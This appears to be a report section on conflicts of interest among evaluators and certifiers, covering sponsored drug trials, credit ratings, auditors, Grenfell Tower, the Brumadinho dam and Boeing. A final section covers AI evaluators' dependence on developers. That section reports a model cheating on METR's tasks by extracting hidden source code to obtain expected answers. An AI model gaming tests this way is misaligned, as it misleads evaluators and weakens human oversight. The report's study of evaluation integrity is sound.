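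She collected 509 published trials and measured each drug's performance relative to the other treatments in the same trial. For example, some trials tested the antidepressant paroxetine against a placebo (a dummy pill). When paroxetine's maker was involved, 47 per cent of patients on the drug responded and 31 per cent of those on placebo did, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without its maker, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent, a gap of 2 points. The 14-point difference between the gaps is the apparent effect of sponsorship for that pair.

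Across all the drugs, sponsorship raised a drug's advantage by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of 0.35 in these trials. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best performer in its trial than the same drug tested against the same rival without the sponsor.

The defenders were partly right. Oostrom found that companies do fund trials of more effective drugs, and that they also pick weaker rivals to test them against. Her comparison removes both effects, and a substantial gap remains. Luck is another possible explanation, because sponsored trials tend to come earlier in a drug's life, and a drug may win approval after lucky early results that later trials fail to repeat. When she used only trials published after approval, the effect fell slightly, to 0.145. It fell further, to 0.10, when she gave more weight to larger trials, so smaller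 trials account for much of it. For antipsychotics alone, she couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

She then looked for the cause. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs had similar doses, lengths and patients. The remaining differences in these features explained almost none of the effect, although her estimate is too imprecise to rule out a considerable share. Publication mattered more. A better result clearly raised the chance that a trial appeared in print if the drug was sponsored, but made little difference if it was not.

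To estimate how much this mattered, she had to make assumptions about the missing trials. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23 per cent had results in her data, so she assumed that about four trials had taken place for every one she could see. If the missing trials resembled the 77 unpublished ones she had found, including them all would remove about 90 per cent of the sponsorship effect. Multiplying only the unpublished trials, a milder assumption, would remove about half. Both figures are rough, but if either is close to right, much of the bias in this literature comes from unfavourable trials going unpublished, and the doctors who ran the individual trials may have reported them accurately.

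If so, requiring companies to announce their trials in advance should reduce the sponsorship effect. Since 2005 an influential group of medical journals has refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. Among registered trials it was roughly zero. These results suggest that registration helps, but they are not conclusive. Only 12 per cent of her sample was ever registered, and a 2007 US law on reporting results and changing attitudes to openness may also have reduced the effect at around the same time.

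Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found another sign of this problem in trials conducted before a drug's approval. Among trials not registered in advance, the number of results jumped at the conventional 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Like the particle readings in Gujarat, these results clustered on the side of a threshold that suited the sponsor.

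### Studies that find little or nothing

Cochrane has long kept its 2017 figures, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, still relies on them. The most important newer evidence is less clear-cut. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Lundh, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) gathered studies that compare trials within the same meta-analysis, which ask nearly the same medical question. This comparison is fairer than most in the Cochrane review. It found no statistically significant difference between commercially funded trials and the rest across 2,725 trials.

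The overall result combines two kinds of study, which were compared in a planned analysis. Studies that classified trials only by who paid found, if anything, slightly smaller effects in commercial trials. Studies that classified trials by whether the funder was in a position to influence them found that trials open to such influence exaggerated the benefit by 12 per cent on average. If an independent trial found that a treatment cut the odds of a relapse to 0.50 of what they had been, a trial open to the funder's influence would put the figure at about 0.44. That is a much smaller distortion than Oostrom found, though the two use different scales and she studied only psychiatric drugs.

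A larger project by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, has pooled data on 4,936 trials and may settle the matter. Preliminary results from about a fifth of the data suggest that commercially funded trials exaggerate intervention effects by roughly 10 per cent. This estimate isn't from the project's main analysis, and more than a third of the pooled trials did not report who had funded them.

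Narrower studies have also found no clear link between industry ties and results. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found essentially no link between industry involvement and the size of effects in trials of heart treatments. But industry had funded 88 per cent of those trials, leaving few others for comparison. A review of 178 trials in hand surgery, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found no relationship between researchers' conflicts of interest and results that suited the funder.

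The oddest exception comes from animal research on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in studies that companies had not funded. One possible reason is that companies need accurate results to decide whether to spend more on a drug, while academics can benefit from publishing striking ones. Yet the conclusions favoured the statin in 18 of 19 company-funded studies and 21 of 28 others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Companies may have measured the benefits without exaggeration even when they overstated them in their summaries.

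Some comparisons find enormous effects, which need to be read as carefully as the null results. In *Meat industry*, the nutrition researcher Nestle (2026) describes a new review of 500 studies of meat and health, 78 of them with industry involvement. She reports that studies with industry ties were 16 times more likely to reach conclusions favourable to meat, but the figure is an odds ratio of 16.4, not a ratio of probabilities. If 20 per cent of independent studies were favourable, it would imply that about 80 per cent of industry-linked ones were, or four times the share. That is still a huge gap, but the studies did not all ask the same question. If an industry funds research into the protein in beef and leaves bowel cancer to others, its studies will produce more favourable findings even when the researchers are impartial.

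### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

Models of credit ratings predict that ratings will be inflated when issuers pay for them and can shop around, but the models can't show how inflated ratings actually were. Some of the best evidence concerns collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were central to the 2008 financial crisis. A CDO pools loans or bonds and divides the income from them into layers called tranches. Investors in the top tranche get their money first, so it usually earns the highest rating, AAA. Issuers want that tranche to be as large as possible because investors will pay more for AAA debt.

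Rating agencies use models to calculate how large a CDO's AAA tranche can safely be. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model did. These adjustments grew over time and were largest for the CDOs that did worst in the model.

Griffin and Tang couldn't explain the analysts' adjustments by factors that might justify overruling a model, such as a CDO manager's unusual skill. The CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, so the adjustments seem to have made the ratings less accurate.

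It is less clear whether the fee caused this. Issuers paid for ratings across this market, so the study can't compare these ratings with ones the same agency made for investors. The agency's analysts may also have shared the general optimism about debt before 2008. Duflo and colleagues cite an earlier paper by the same two researchers that helps a little, because it compares two teams within one agency. It found that the staff who monitored existing CDOs judged them more accurately than the more business-minded staff who had issued the ratings. The disagreement between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Shared optimism about the market can't easily explain why two teams at the same firm differed.

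*The Credit Rating Crisis*, a study of the same collapse, found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. The study describes this as only suggestive evidence of ratings shopping.

A change in who paid for bond ratings in the 1970s gives a cleaner test of the fee's effect. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to match. The rise was concentrated in bonds where the agency had more to gain, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

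Economic changes in 1974, such as the recession, should have affected both agencies' views of the same bond. Standard & Poor's might have changed its methods for an unrelated reason that year, but it would be a strange coincidence if the new methods favoured the most lucrative bonds. The study doesn't establish which agency's ratings were right. Moody's may have been accurate all along and Standard & Poor's too strict, in which case the fee led Standard & Poor's to correct an error.

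Duflo and colleagues summarise a study by Strobl and Xia, which found a similar pattern in more recent ratings. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### Cars, company accounts and carbon credits

A much larger sample comes from car exhaust tests in New York State, where drivers choose which private garage tests their car. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The law limits what garages can charge, but they can still compete by being lenient.

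The main reason for caution about the pass rates is that busy areas with many garages might have newer or better-kept cars. That wouldn't explain why drivers whose cars failed were more likely to switch garages when there were others nearby. Each driver also pays little, and no garage depends on any one of them, so the pressure must come from many small customers who all want a pass.

The field evidence from company auditing is mixed, despite the large literature on it. From 2001, American listed companies had to disclose what they paid their auditors for other work, such as consulting and tax advice. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found more signs of massaged profits at companies that bought relatively more of this work. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor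 Independence?*, challenged the result and found that it depended heavily on how one measured both the fees and the signs of massaged profits.

In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied a warning that auditors' clients dread, a formal statement that the company may not survive the year. Auditors with large non-audit fees were no less likely to issue one. The researchers thought fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation kept auditors honest. That is plausible here, because a company that collapses months after a clean audit is likely to cause an immediate scandal.

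These studies are good evidence that additional consulting income doesn't make auditors much more lenient. They are weak evidence about the client-pays model, because clients hired and paid every auditor studied. If being on the client's side is enough to bias a judgement, as the experiments with buyers' and sellers' agents suggested, then auditors with small consulting fees and auditors with large ones will share the bias, and comparing them won't reveal it. But the null results aren't evidence that the bias exists, either.

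The errors in carbon credits are plainly large, but it is hard to say how much the auditors contributed to them. A developer who protects a forest or hands out efficient stoves can sell credits for the emissions avoided once an outside auditor has verified the figures. The developer chooses and pays that auditor. Probst and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Assessment of the Achieved Emission Reductions of Carbon Crediting Projects*, estimated that under 16 per cent of the credits from the projects they examined represented real reductions. Coglianese and Giles (2025), in *Auditors Can't Save Carbon Offsets*, argue that more auditing won't fix this market while developers choose and pay the auditors.

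Verifiers may well be pliant when they approve inflated carbon credits, but they could approve nearly all of them without breaking any rule. The number of credits depends on a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the project, which nobody can observe. If the approved method lets the developer assume that loggers would have cleared the whole forest, an honest verifier can only confirm that the developer followed the method. To separate the effect of bad methods from that of pliant verifiers, someone would have to assign verifiers to projects at random and pay them from a common fund, as researchers did with auditors in Gujarat.

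### Where the effect is strong

The studies use different units, so a risk ratio can't meaningfully be ranked against a standard deviation. Within the studies, though, the effect varies in fairly consistent ways.

Findings tend to differ more when researchers compare two interested parties than when they compare an interested party with a neutral one. In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect was 0.25 standard deviations when companies had funded all the trials of a pair of drugs, and 0.16 when the comparison included trials without a sponsor. This is roughly what one would expect if each company pushes results in favor of its own drug. This difference also explains why studies that find little bias have often compared people with similar interests, such as auditors who all work for the companies they audit.

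A sponsor's influence over the work seems to matter more than its money. In the 2023 review by Nejstgaard and colleagues, the exaggeration appeared only in the studies that looked at whether the funder could affect how researchers designed, ran or reported the trial. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* fits this reasonably well. Of the trials funded only by companies, 92 per cent favoured the sponsor, compared with 80 per cent of those funded by companies and others together. Doctors cite successful trials more, which probably inflates both figures.

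Discretion also matters, but less simply than the experiments with forensic experts might suggest. A psychiatrist scoring a patient's depression has room to be generous, as does an analyst adjusting a CDO's rating beyond the model. A reading of particles in a chimney leaves very little room, yet some of the largest distortions on record are in those readings. The auditors in Gujarat could misreport without discretion because, under the ordinary system, hardly anyone was going to repeat the measurement. Once they knew that an engineer might repeat it and that the factory could no longer replace them, the same audit firms reported far more of the pollution that was there. Investors in CDOs had no comparable check, although other staff at one agency were already producing more accurate figures.

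## How have safety certifiers come to approve things that were unsafe?

The engineers who repeated pollution readings in Gujarat could count the false ones, but they couldn't see the dealings between the auditor and the factory. Public inquiries and courts can investigate such dealings by demanding emails, drafts and testimony. They usually investigate only after people have died, so their records can't show how often certifiers give way to clients.

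In a hypothetical set of 900 certified dams, three collapse, and investigators find that accommodating engineers approved two of them. If such engineers approved only 100 of the 900 dams, their dams collapsed at sixteen times the rate of the rest. If they approved 600, the two rates were equal, and their leniency did no visible harm. Investigators can't tell which is true from the collapses alone, and nobody reads the emails about the 897 dams that held.

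The records are much better at showing how an individual approval came about, including whether the certifier accommodated the sponsor or was deceived by it. A certifier was deceived if it would have refused the certificate if the sponsor had shared what it knew, and it was accommodating if it already had good reason to refuse, or at least to ask another question. Both can be true, as with the cladding on Grenfell Tower.

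### The panels on Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. The flames spread so fast mainly because the cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns well, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), part of its final report, traces how the panels got a certificate.

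Arconic, which made the cladding panels used on Grenfell Tower, needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA) because British housing projects always required one. The BBA was a commercial body funded by fees from the manufacturers whose products it certified.

In December 2004 a French laboratory tested Arconic's cladding panels in two forms. Riveted flat to a frame, they seemed to earn a B in the European fire classification. Folded into trays called cassettes, the form later used at Grenfell, they gave off so much heat that the laboratory stopped the test after 850 seconds. Arconic treated the second result as a fluke, didn't repeat the test, and told customers that the panels were class B in either form. Even the B for the riveted panels was doubtful, because in 2016 Claude Wehrle, the Arconic employee who dealt with the British Board of Agrément, wrote to colleagues that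 the company had got it by "arranging" the system to pass.

In May 2007 the BBA's project manager asked Wehrle for fire data on the standard panel. Wehrle sent the riveted result, called it "the fire reaction certificate for our product", and didn't mention the other test, although the contract required Arconic to disclose all its data. That September, while the application was still open, Arconic's marketing manager heard a speaker in Oslo ask what responsibility a supplier would bear if a building with such panels caught fire and killed 60 to 70 people. He was worried enough to suggest costing a switch to fire-retardant panels.

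The inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately and dishonestly concealed the failed test. Arconic denies misleading any certification body, The Independent reports. The BBA suspended the certificate in November 2018, the same month it learnt of the test. This suggests that the concealment mattered, though by then the BBA also knew from the Grenfell Tower fire how dangerous the panels could be.

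But the BBA also had enough information in its own files to stop it. According to the French report it received, class B applied only to the riveted form. Some BBA staff knew that changing a panel's shape could change how it burned. The project manager, who told the inquiry that fire performance was not his field, thought the fixing method was irrelevant because the BBA was assessing the panel as it left the factory. Arconic had asked for that approach. It was a poor choice of scope because a panel in that state could not be put through the European test and would not be installed on a building.

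The certificate appeared in January 2008 and covered both forms without distinguishing between them. It also said that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". Class 0 was a British rating that official guidance accepted for cladding on tall buildings, but the BBA had no Class 0 test of the polyethylene version. One of its managers argued that the phrase was never meant to say that the panels had achieved Class 0, and that a careful reader would have understood this from the rest of the section, though he conceded that the wording was poor. Wehrle reviewed the text at least three times, and the BBA accepted his proposed wording each time.

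### A certificate that sent buyers back to the manufacturer

Kingspan's K15, a combustible foam, made up only about 5 per cent of Grenfell Tower's insulation. The inquiry examined it because of how Kingspan had tested and marketed it, so this case depends a little less on hindsight than that of the cladding panels.

Official guidance required insulation on a building over 18 metres tall to be of limited combustibility, unless a full-size section of the proposed wall passed a large fire test. K15 was never of limited combustibility, so it had to be used in a wall that passed the test. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory privatised in 1997, had developed that test and for many years was the only organisation in the country able to run it.

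A wall containing Kingspan's K15 foam passed a fire test in May 2005, but the result applied only to that wall. Kingspan changed the foam in 2006, and in December 2007 a wall with the new foam burned so fiercely that BRE ended the test early in case the laboratory caught fire. Ivor Meredith, a Kingspan project leader, described the result to his managers as a "raging inferno".

Meredith's report set out two versions of BRE's comments. Unofficially, BRE staff had told Kingspan that the insulation was fully involved in the fire and went on burning after the flame source was out, and that they didn't remember the earlier product behaving like that. Officially, BRE said that the whole wall had failed and no single component could be held responsible. Two days later Meredith emailed Sarah Colwell, a senior BRE scientist, asking her to confirm that BRE would keep to the official statement. BRE's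 witnesses denied giving two sets of comments. The inquiry believed Meredith, largely because he had written it all down at the time.

The official line was true, since the test does assess a whole wall. But BRE could choose how much to report, and it left out what a buyer of the foam most needed to know. Kingspan's managers later gave the same reason for continuing to sell the foam, saying that another component might have caused the failure. Three more walls with the new foam failed in 2008.

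Meanwhile the BBA was drafting a certificate for K15. In its first draft, in June 2008, it described the foam as combustible and limited its use to buildings with no storey above 18 metres. Meredith told colleagues that publishing this would be a "disaster". Kingspan asked for changes, and in the final version the BBA told anyone with a taller building to seek advice from the certificate holder, which was Kingspan. Kingspan almost always told them that K15 was suitable. The BBA also gave the foam a Class 0 rating, in words taken from a Kingspan brochure, although it had no test of the current product to support the rating.

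Here too the sponsor deceived the certifier. Kingspan didn't tell the BBA about the four failures, or that the 2005 test had used a foam Kingspan no longer made. Its staff had planned to slip that test into the certificate late, so that the BBA would have little time to scrutinize it. Meredith warned that the BBA would examine the data closely, but the BBA pasted Kingspan's wording into the certificate. Two months after publication, the BBA asked to make the text clearer. A Kingspan manager wrote "Let the file gather dust, guys" when he forwarded the request to his team.

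Incompetence is a serious rival explanation, because for years nobody at the BBA had any real expertise in how materials burn. But ignorance alone should produce errors that hurt manufacturers as well as errors that help them, and on the 18-metre limit the BBA started with the right answer and changed it to the one Kingspan wanted. That still doesn't prove that anyone at the BBA wanted to please Kingspan. A manufacturer objects only to the parts of a draft that hurt its sales, so a certifier that accepts every comment will issue a flattering certificate even if its staff are merely busy. The inquiry, however, found an "ingrained willingness to cultivate customers", and thought it likely that the same thing had happened with other certificates, because the conflict of interest was built into the BBA's business. That inference is reasonable, although the inquiry had investigated only two certificates.

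The approvals also affected the product. Kingspan kept trying to make the new foam perform better in fire until May 2009, when Local Authority Building Control, which represents council building inspectors, issued its own certificate for K15. A manager then told staff to stop the work.

### A laboratory that knew

Most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower was RS5000, made by Celotex, which wanted a share of Kingspan's market. In February 2014 a wall containing it failed BRE's large fire test. The second attempt passed in May, after Celotex added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards at two heights, one of them level with the upper temperature sensors, and covered the boards with thinner cladding panels than it used elsewhere on the wall.

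BRE's report left the boards out of its description of the wall, although one of its photographs showed them. Celotex asked BRE to remove the photograph, giving a false reason. BRE kept it in, and two members of staff who checked the report missed the discrepancy. Celotex then decided not to ask again in case that led BRE to correct the description. Celotex had already prepared a version of its internal slides that didn't mention the boards.

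Philip Clark, who ran BRE's test hall and wrote the report, said he hadn't known about the boards. The inquiry didn't believe him. Celotex had delivered the materials openly, and the contractor had built the wall over several days without hiding anything. Clark's helmet camera recorded him remarking that the flame had died down "now that the board is there". He had also advised Celotex on how to do better after the first failure. BRE as an organisation may not have known about the boards, but the employee it relied on to describe the wall did, and Celotex deceived its own customers.

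His motive is harder to explain. The inquiry found no evidence that he stood to gain personally. He may have thought that customers could test whatever wall they liked as long as the report described it, but that doesn't explain why his report didn't describe it. BRE had given him no training in independence, and it had gradually come to see its job as helping clients solve their problems. This is about as close as a real case comes to moral seduction over years, and it fits the experiments in which even people paid a flat fee favoured their own side.

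BRE's case fits the economic models less well. They predict leniency when clients can switch to another evaluator, but for much of this period only BRE offered British manufacturers this test. BRE still needed the work, however, and the inquiry judged that after privatisation it sacrificed rigour and independence for "financial sustainability".

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which was supposed to oversee testing bodies such as BRE, watched only one of BRE's large fire tests between 2008 and 2016. In 2021 a UKAS assessor wrote a critical report on BRE. BRE objected, and UKAS replaced the report with a milder one without consulting the assessor, then withdrew that one too. UKAS did send the same assessor back that summer, and he made many adverse findings. But UKAS was in a weak position, because it could only suspend or withdraw accreditation, which was voluntary.

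Convenience, like a wish to please, can lead certifiers to approve unsafe designs. NHBC, the country's largest private building control body, had spent two years asking Kingspan for better evidence on K15. In July 2016 it announced that it would accept some common wall designs containing K15 or RS5000 without a separate assessment of each building. One of its managers said that the assessments it received were often poor and that reviewing so many similar ones was a burden. NHBC could have rejected the poor assessments, but that would have meant more work and more arguments with builders.

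### A dam with a safety factor of 1.09

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back waste from an iron ore mine collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil. The collapse killed 272 people, including two unborn children. Four months earlier, engineers at the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable. According to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026), a specialist auditor must make such a declaration twice a year or the operation has to stop.

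The mining company Vale, which owned the dam, therefore needed TÜV SÜD's signature. TÜV SÜD had contracts with Vale worth €4 million at and around the site, according to the BBC's *Brazil dam*. Under one of them, it was to assess the danger of liquefaction, in which solid waste suddenly flows like a liquid, and to suggest remedies. TÜV SÜD was therefore both Vale's consultant and its external auditor, according to a forensic report quoted by Brasil de Fato. If it had refused to sign the declaration, it would have been failing a dam that Vale was paying it to help make safe.

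Engineers express a dam's stability as a factor of safety, which is the strength of the material divided by the stress pushing it to slide. At a factor of 1, the dam is about to fail. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) reports that TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for the case in which the waste gives way before water can drain out of it. At that factor, the dam would reach the point of failure if the waste were only about 8 per cent weaker than the engineers thought. The calculation depended on water-pressure readings that the summary calls unreliable, and nobody had correctly installed the instruments that track movement inside the dam.

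The engineers used their discretion to decide what safety factor was high enough. The BBC reports that emails seized by investigators show TÜV SÜD's analyses fell short of the official level for certification. Fox News (2019), relaying the BBC's account, says that the firm then changed its certification process. The families suing TÜV SÜD argue that it used a lower standard than international practice requires. The firm replies that the declarations complied with the law and technical standards. A court in Munich has decided to ask a geotechnical expert whether a factor of 1.09 was enough, according to Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026).

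Internal documents from May 2018 are the best evidence of motive. According to the claimants' case, as Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026) describes it, staff warned in these documents that TÜV SÜD might lose contracts with Vale if it refused to certify the dam. State prosecutors say the emails suggest that the Brazilian staff and a German manager knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. How to classify this depends partly on what Vale said. It is pliant conformism in its plainest form if staff merely guessed that a refusal would lose them work, but closer to coercion if Vale told them so.

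In 2003 auditors reported that the dam's factor of safety was below a satisfactory level, and one recommended studying liquefaction, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse*. Prosecutors say that other certifiers also pointed out risks before TÜV SÜD approved the dam. If Vale stopped using stricter consultants because of their warnings, it was selecting for leniency, in addition to any pressure it applied. But warnings from some firms and later approval from another don't by themselves show why Vale changed firms.

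Deception of the evaluator seems to have played a much smaller part here than at Grenfell. Insurance Journal's *Brazil Miner Vale Knew Its Tailings Dam Had Higher Risk of Collapse* (2019) reports that in October 2018 an internal Vale document put the dam's risk of failure at twice the maximum the company's guidelines allowed. But the narrow margin was in TÜV SÜD's own calculation, so it didn't need a hidden test result to see the problem.

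The case for honest error rests on how the dam failed. Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, describe a sudden collapse. According to Claims Journal's *Vale Report Blames Water Level for Brazil Mining Waste Dam Disaster* (2019), Robertson later said that Vale and its consultants knew the water level was too high and were slowly lowering it, but that Vale was less aware that iron had bonded the waste together and made it potentially very brittle. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Brumadinho Engineering History* takes the panel's report to mean that neither the owners nor their consultants had fully understood how marginal the dam's stability was. The forensic report says the opposite, that Vale and TÜV SÜD both knew. Both could be partly right, since engineers may know that a dam's safety margin is thin without knowing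 that it would fail without warning, and so could sincerely expect to have time to fix it. That would help explain the signature, but a stability declaration is also supposed to cover the period before the repairs.

TÜV SÜD says its declaration described the dam's condition when Vale received the document. It maintains that the dam was stable then, that an official inspection in November 2018 raised no safety concerns, and that nobody has conclusively shown that the declaration caused the collapse. The claimants answer that refusing to declare the dam stable would have led to evacuations, work restrictions and warnings to the people below. Those people needed to know whether the dam would remain stable, and it collapsed four months after the declaration.

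No court has yet settled the dispute. On 2 December 2026 the Munich court began hearing three engineers in a civil case in which 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities seek more than €600 million. iG expects a ruling in 2027. A separate German criminal investigation may run out of time. In Brazil, criminal hearings began in February 2026, with 76 planned up to May 2027, according to Correio Braziliense's *Tragédia de Brumadinho* (2026). In March an appeals court refused to halt the prosecution of three TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale, according to Folhapress' *Justiça rejeita habeas corpus e mantém ação penal contra 4 réus* (2026). Costa's *Brumadinho* (2026) reports that in June a higher court took up requests that could still invalidate the criminal proceedings.

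### When the evaluator works for the manufacturer

Boeing employed some of the people who evaluated its aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it depends on manufacturers' employees for labour and technical knowledge, and authorises them to do much of the work on its behalf. These employees represent the FAA, while the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

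The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account by Congress. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the main causes the committee identified included production pressure, faulty assumptions about the design, a "culture of concealment" and conflicted representation. The conflicted representation involved employees who answered to both Boeing and the FAA.

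Much of what the House committee found was deception. *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* (Airline Weekly) reports that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots "in several critical instances", and concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. But people inside Boeing had raised concerns about MCAS, which the company dismissed or dealt with inadequately, according to AirInsight (2020). The investigators also found that everyone working on the programme could see the pressure to keep to the schedule. Employees could therefore tell which answers would cause trouble without being threatened.

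Delegation makes it hard to say whether Boeing deceived the evaluator. If one of the FAA's representatives inside Boeing knew of a problem and kept quiet, someone acting for the FAA had the information but the agency itself didn't. In that case, the representative would have accommodated Boeing and the FAA would have been deceived. The committee didn't regard the FAA as merely a victim, however, and called its oversight "grossly insufficient".

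Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan. The evidence that Boeing withheld information is stronger than the evidence that any particular representative skewed a judgement to suit the company. Some of the errors were probably honest, since the committee blamed faulty technical assumptions as well as secrecy, and engineers can make such assumptions without pressure. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, quotes the report's conclusion that the crashes had no single cause.

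With stronger powers to demand documents, the FAA might have uncovered what Boeing's managers kept from it, but those powers would have done little about a representative who already had the documents and preferred not to object.

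## How do AI evaluators depend on the companies they assess, and has it affected what they report?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, do most of their own product testing, as Boeing did. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on what the model can do and how they tested it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to whoever ran it. The developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations themselves.

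The remaining 166 or so are by outsiders. The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. The mapping includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. A simple count also gives a short quiz the same weight as a month's investigation, so outsiders may matter more or less than their 32 per cent share suggests.

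### Fees, donations and free tokens

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment or free use of its models, and that some decline. It also says that no payment depends on the result.

Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, generally asks the companies that commission its evaluations for a fair market fee. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it does so because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry that pays its assessors properly. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants or investments from companies whose models it tests or expects to test. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on that company's evaluation.

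This is still the client-pays model, but on better terms than in Gujarat, because a market fee covers the cost of the work and the fees there did not. However, a company that dislikes an evaluation can still decline to commission another.

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, won't take money from the companies it assesses. It relies mainly on donations and no longer accepts any from employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes, METR's founder, had earlier written that it was open to gifts from such employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

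METR does accept free tokens, the units in which developers measure and bill the use of their models, and uses many of them for evaluations, research and engineering. Barnes gave this as one reason METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and noted that several developers provided free access even when METR was not evaluating anything for them. With $71 million, METR could presumably buy many of the tokens it needs, so the free ones give developers less influence over it than they would over a poorer evaluator.

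METR also competes with developers for staff. Barnes said METR had to hire people who might otherwise work at those companies, where pay was rising rapidly. Auditors face a similar situation when clients offer them jobs.

### What the developer lets the evaluator see

An evaluator can get funding elsewhere, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model. For METR's pre-deployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and supplied a guide to setting up the tests.

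METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

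METR treated none of these figures as robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR was therefore relying partly on evidence from the company it was evaluating to answer a question that its own test could not settle.

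A developer can also choose how much of its evidence to hand over. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace entry-level researchers, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The lowest answer they could give was that replacement within three months was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Five people at first gave a different answer, and four of them changed it to "unlikely" after Anthropic went back to them.

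METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that following up only the worrying answers could make the risk look lower than it is. A boiler engineer who repeats a test only when the reading is too high would bias the results in the same way. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people it followed up with, but METR had seen only summaries of those conversations.

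Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for presenting conclusions that rest on facts the reader doesn't get to see. He doesn't mean it as an insult and expects to change the term. The practice lets a company inform the public about a risk without giving its secrets to competitors, but readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement where they can't check it.

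An evaluator who gets too little information from a company can make her best guess, but then a company with something to hide benefits from staying silent. She can instead mark the company down for its silence, but people who know more can then dismiss her as ill-informed. Shlegeris says this happened to AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers on safety. It initially rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, which made the ratings less credible to some staff at Google DeepMind.

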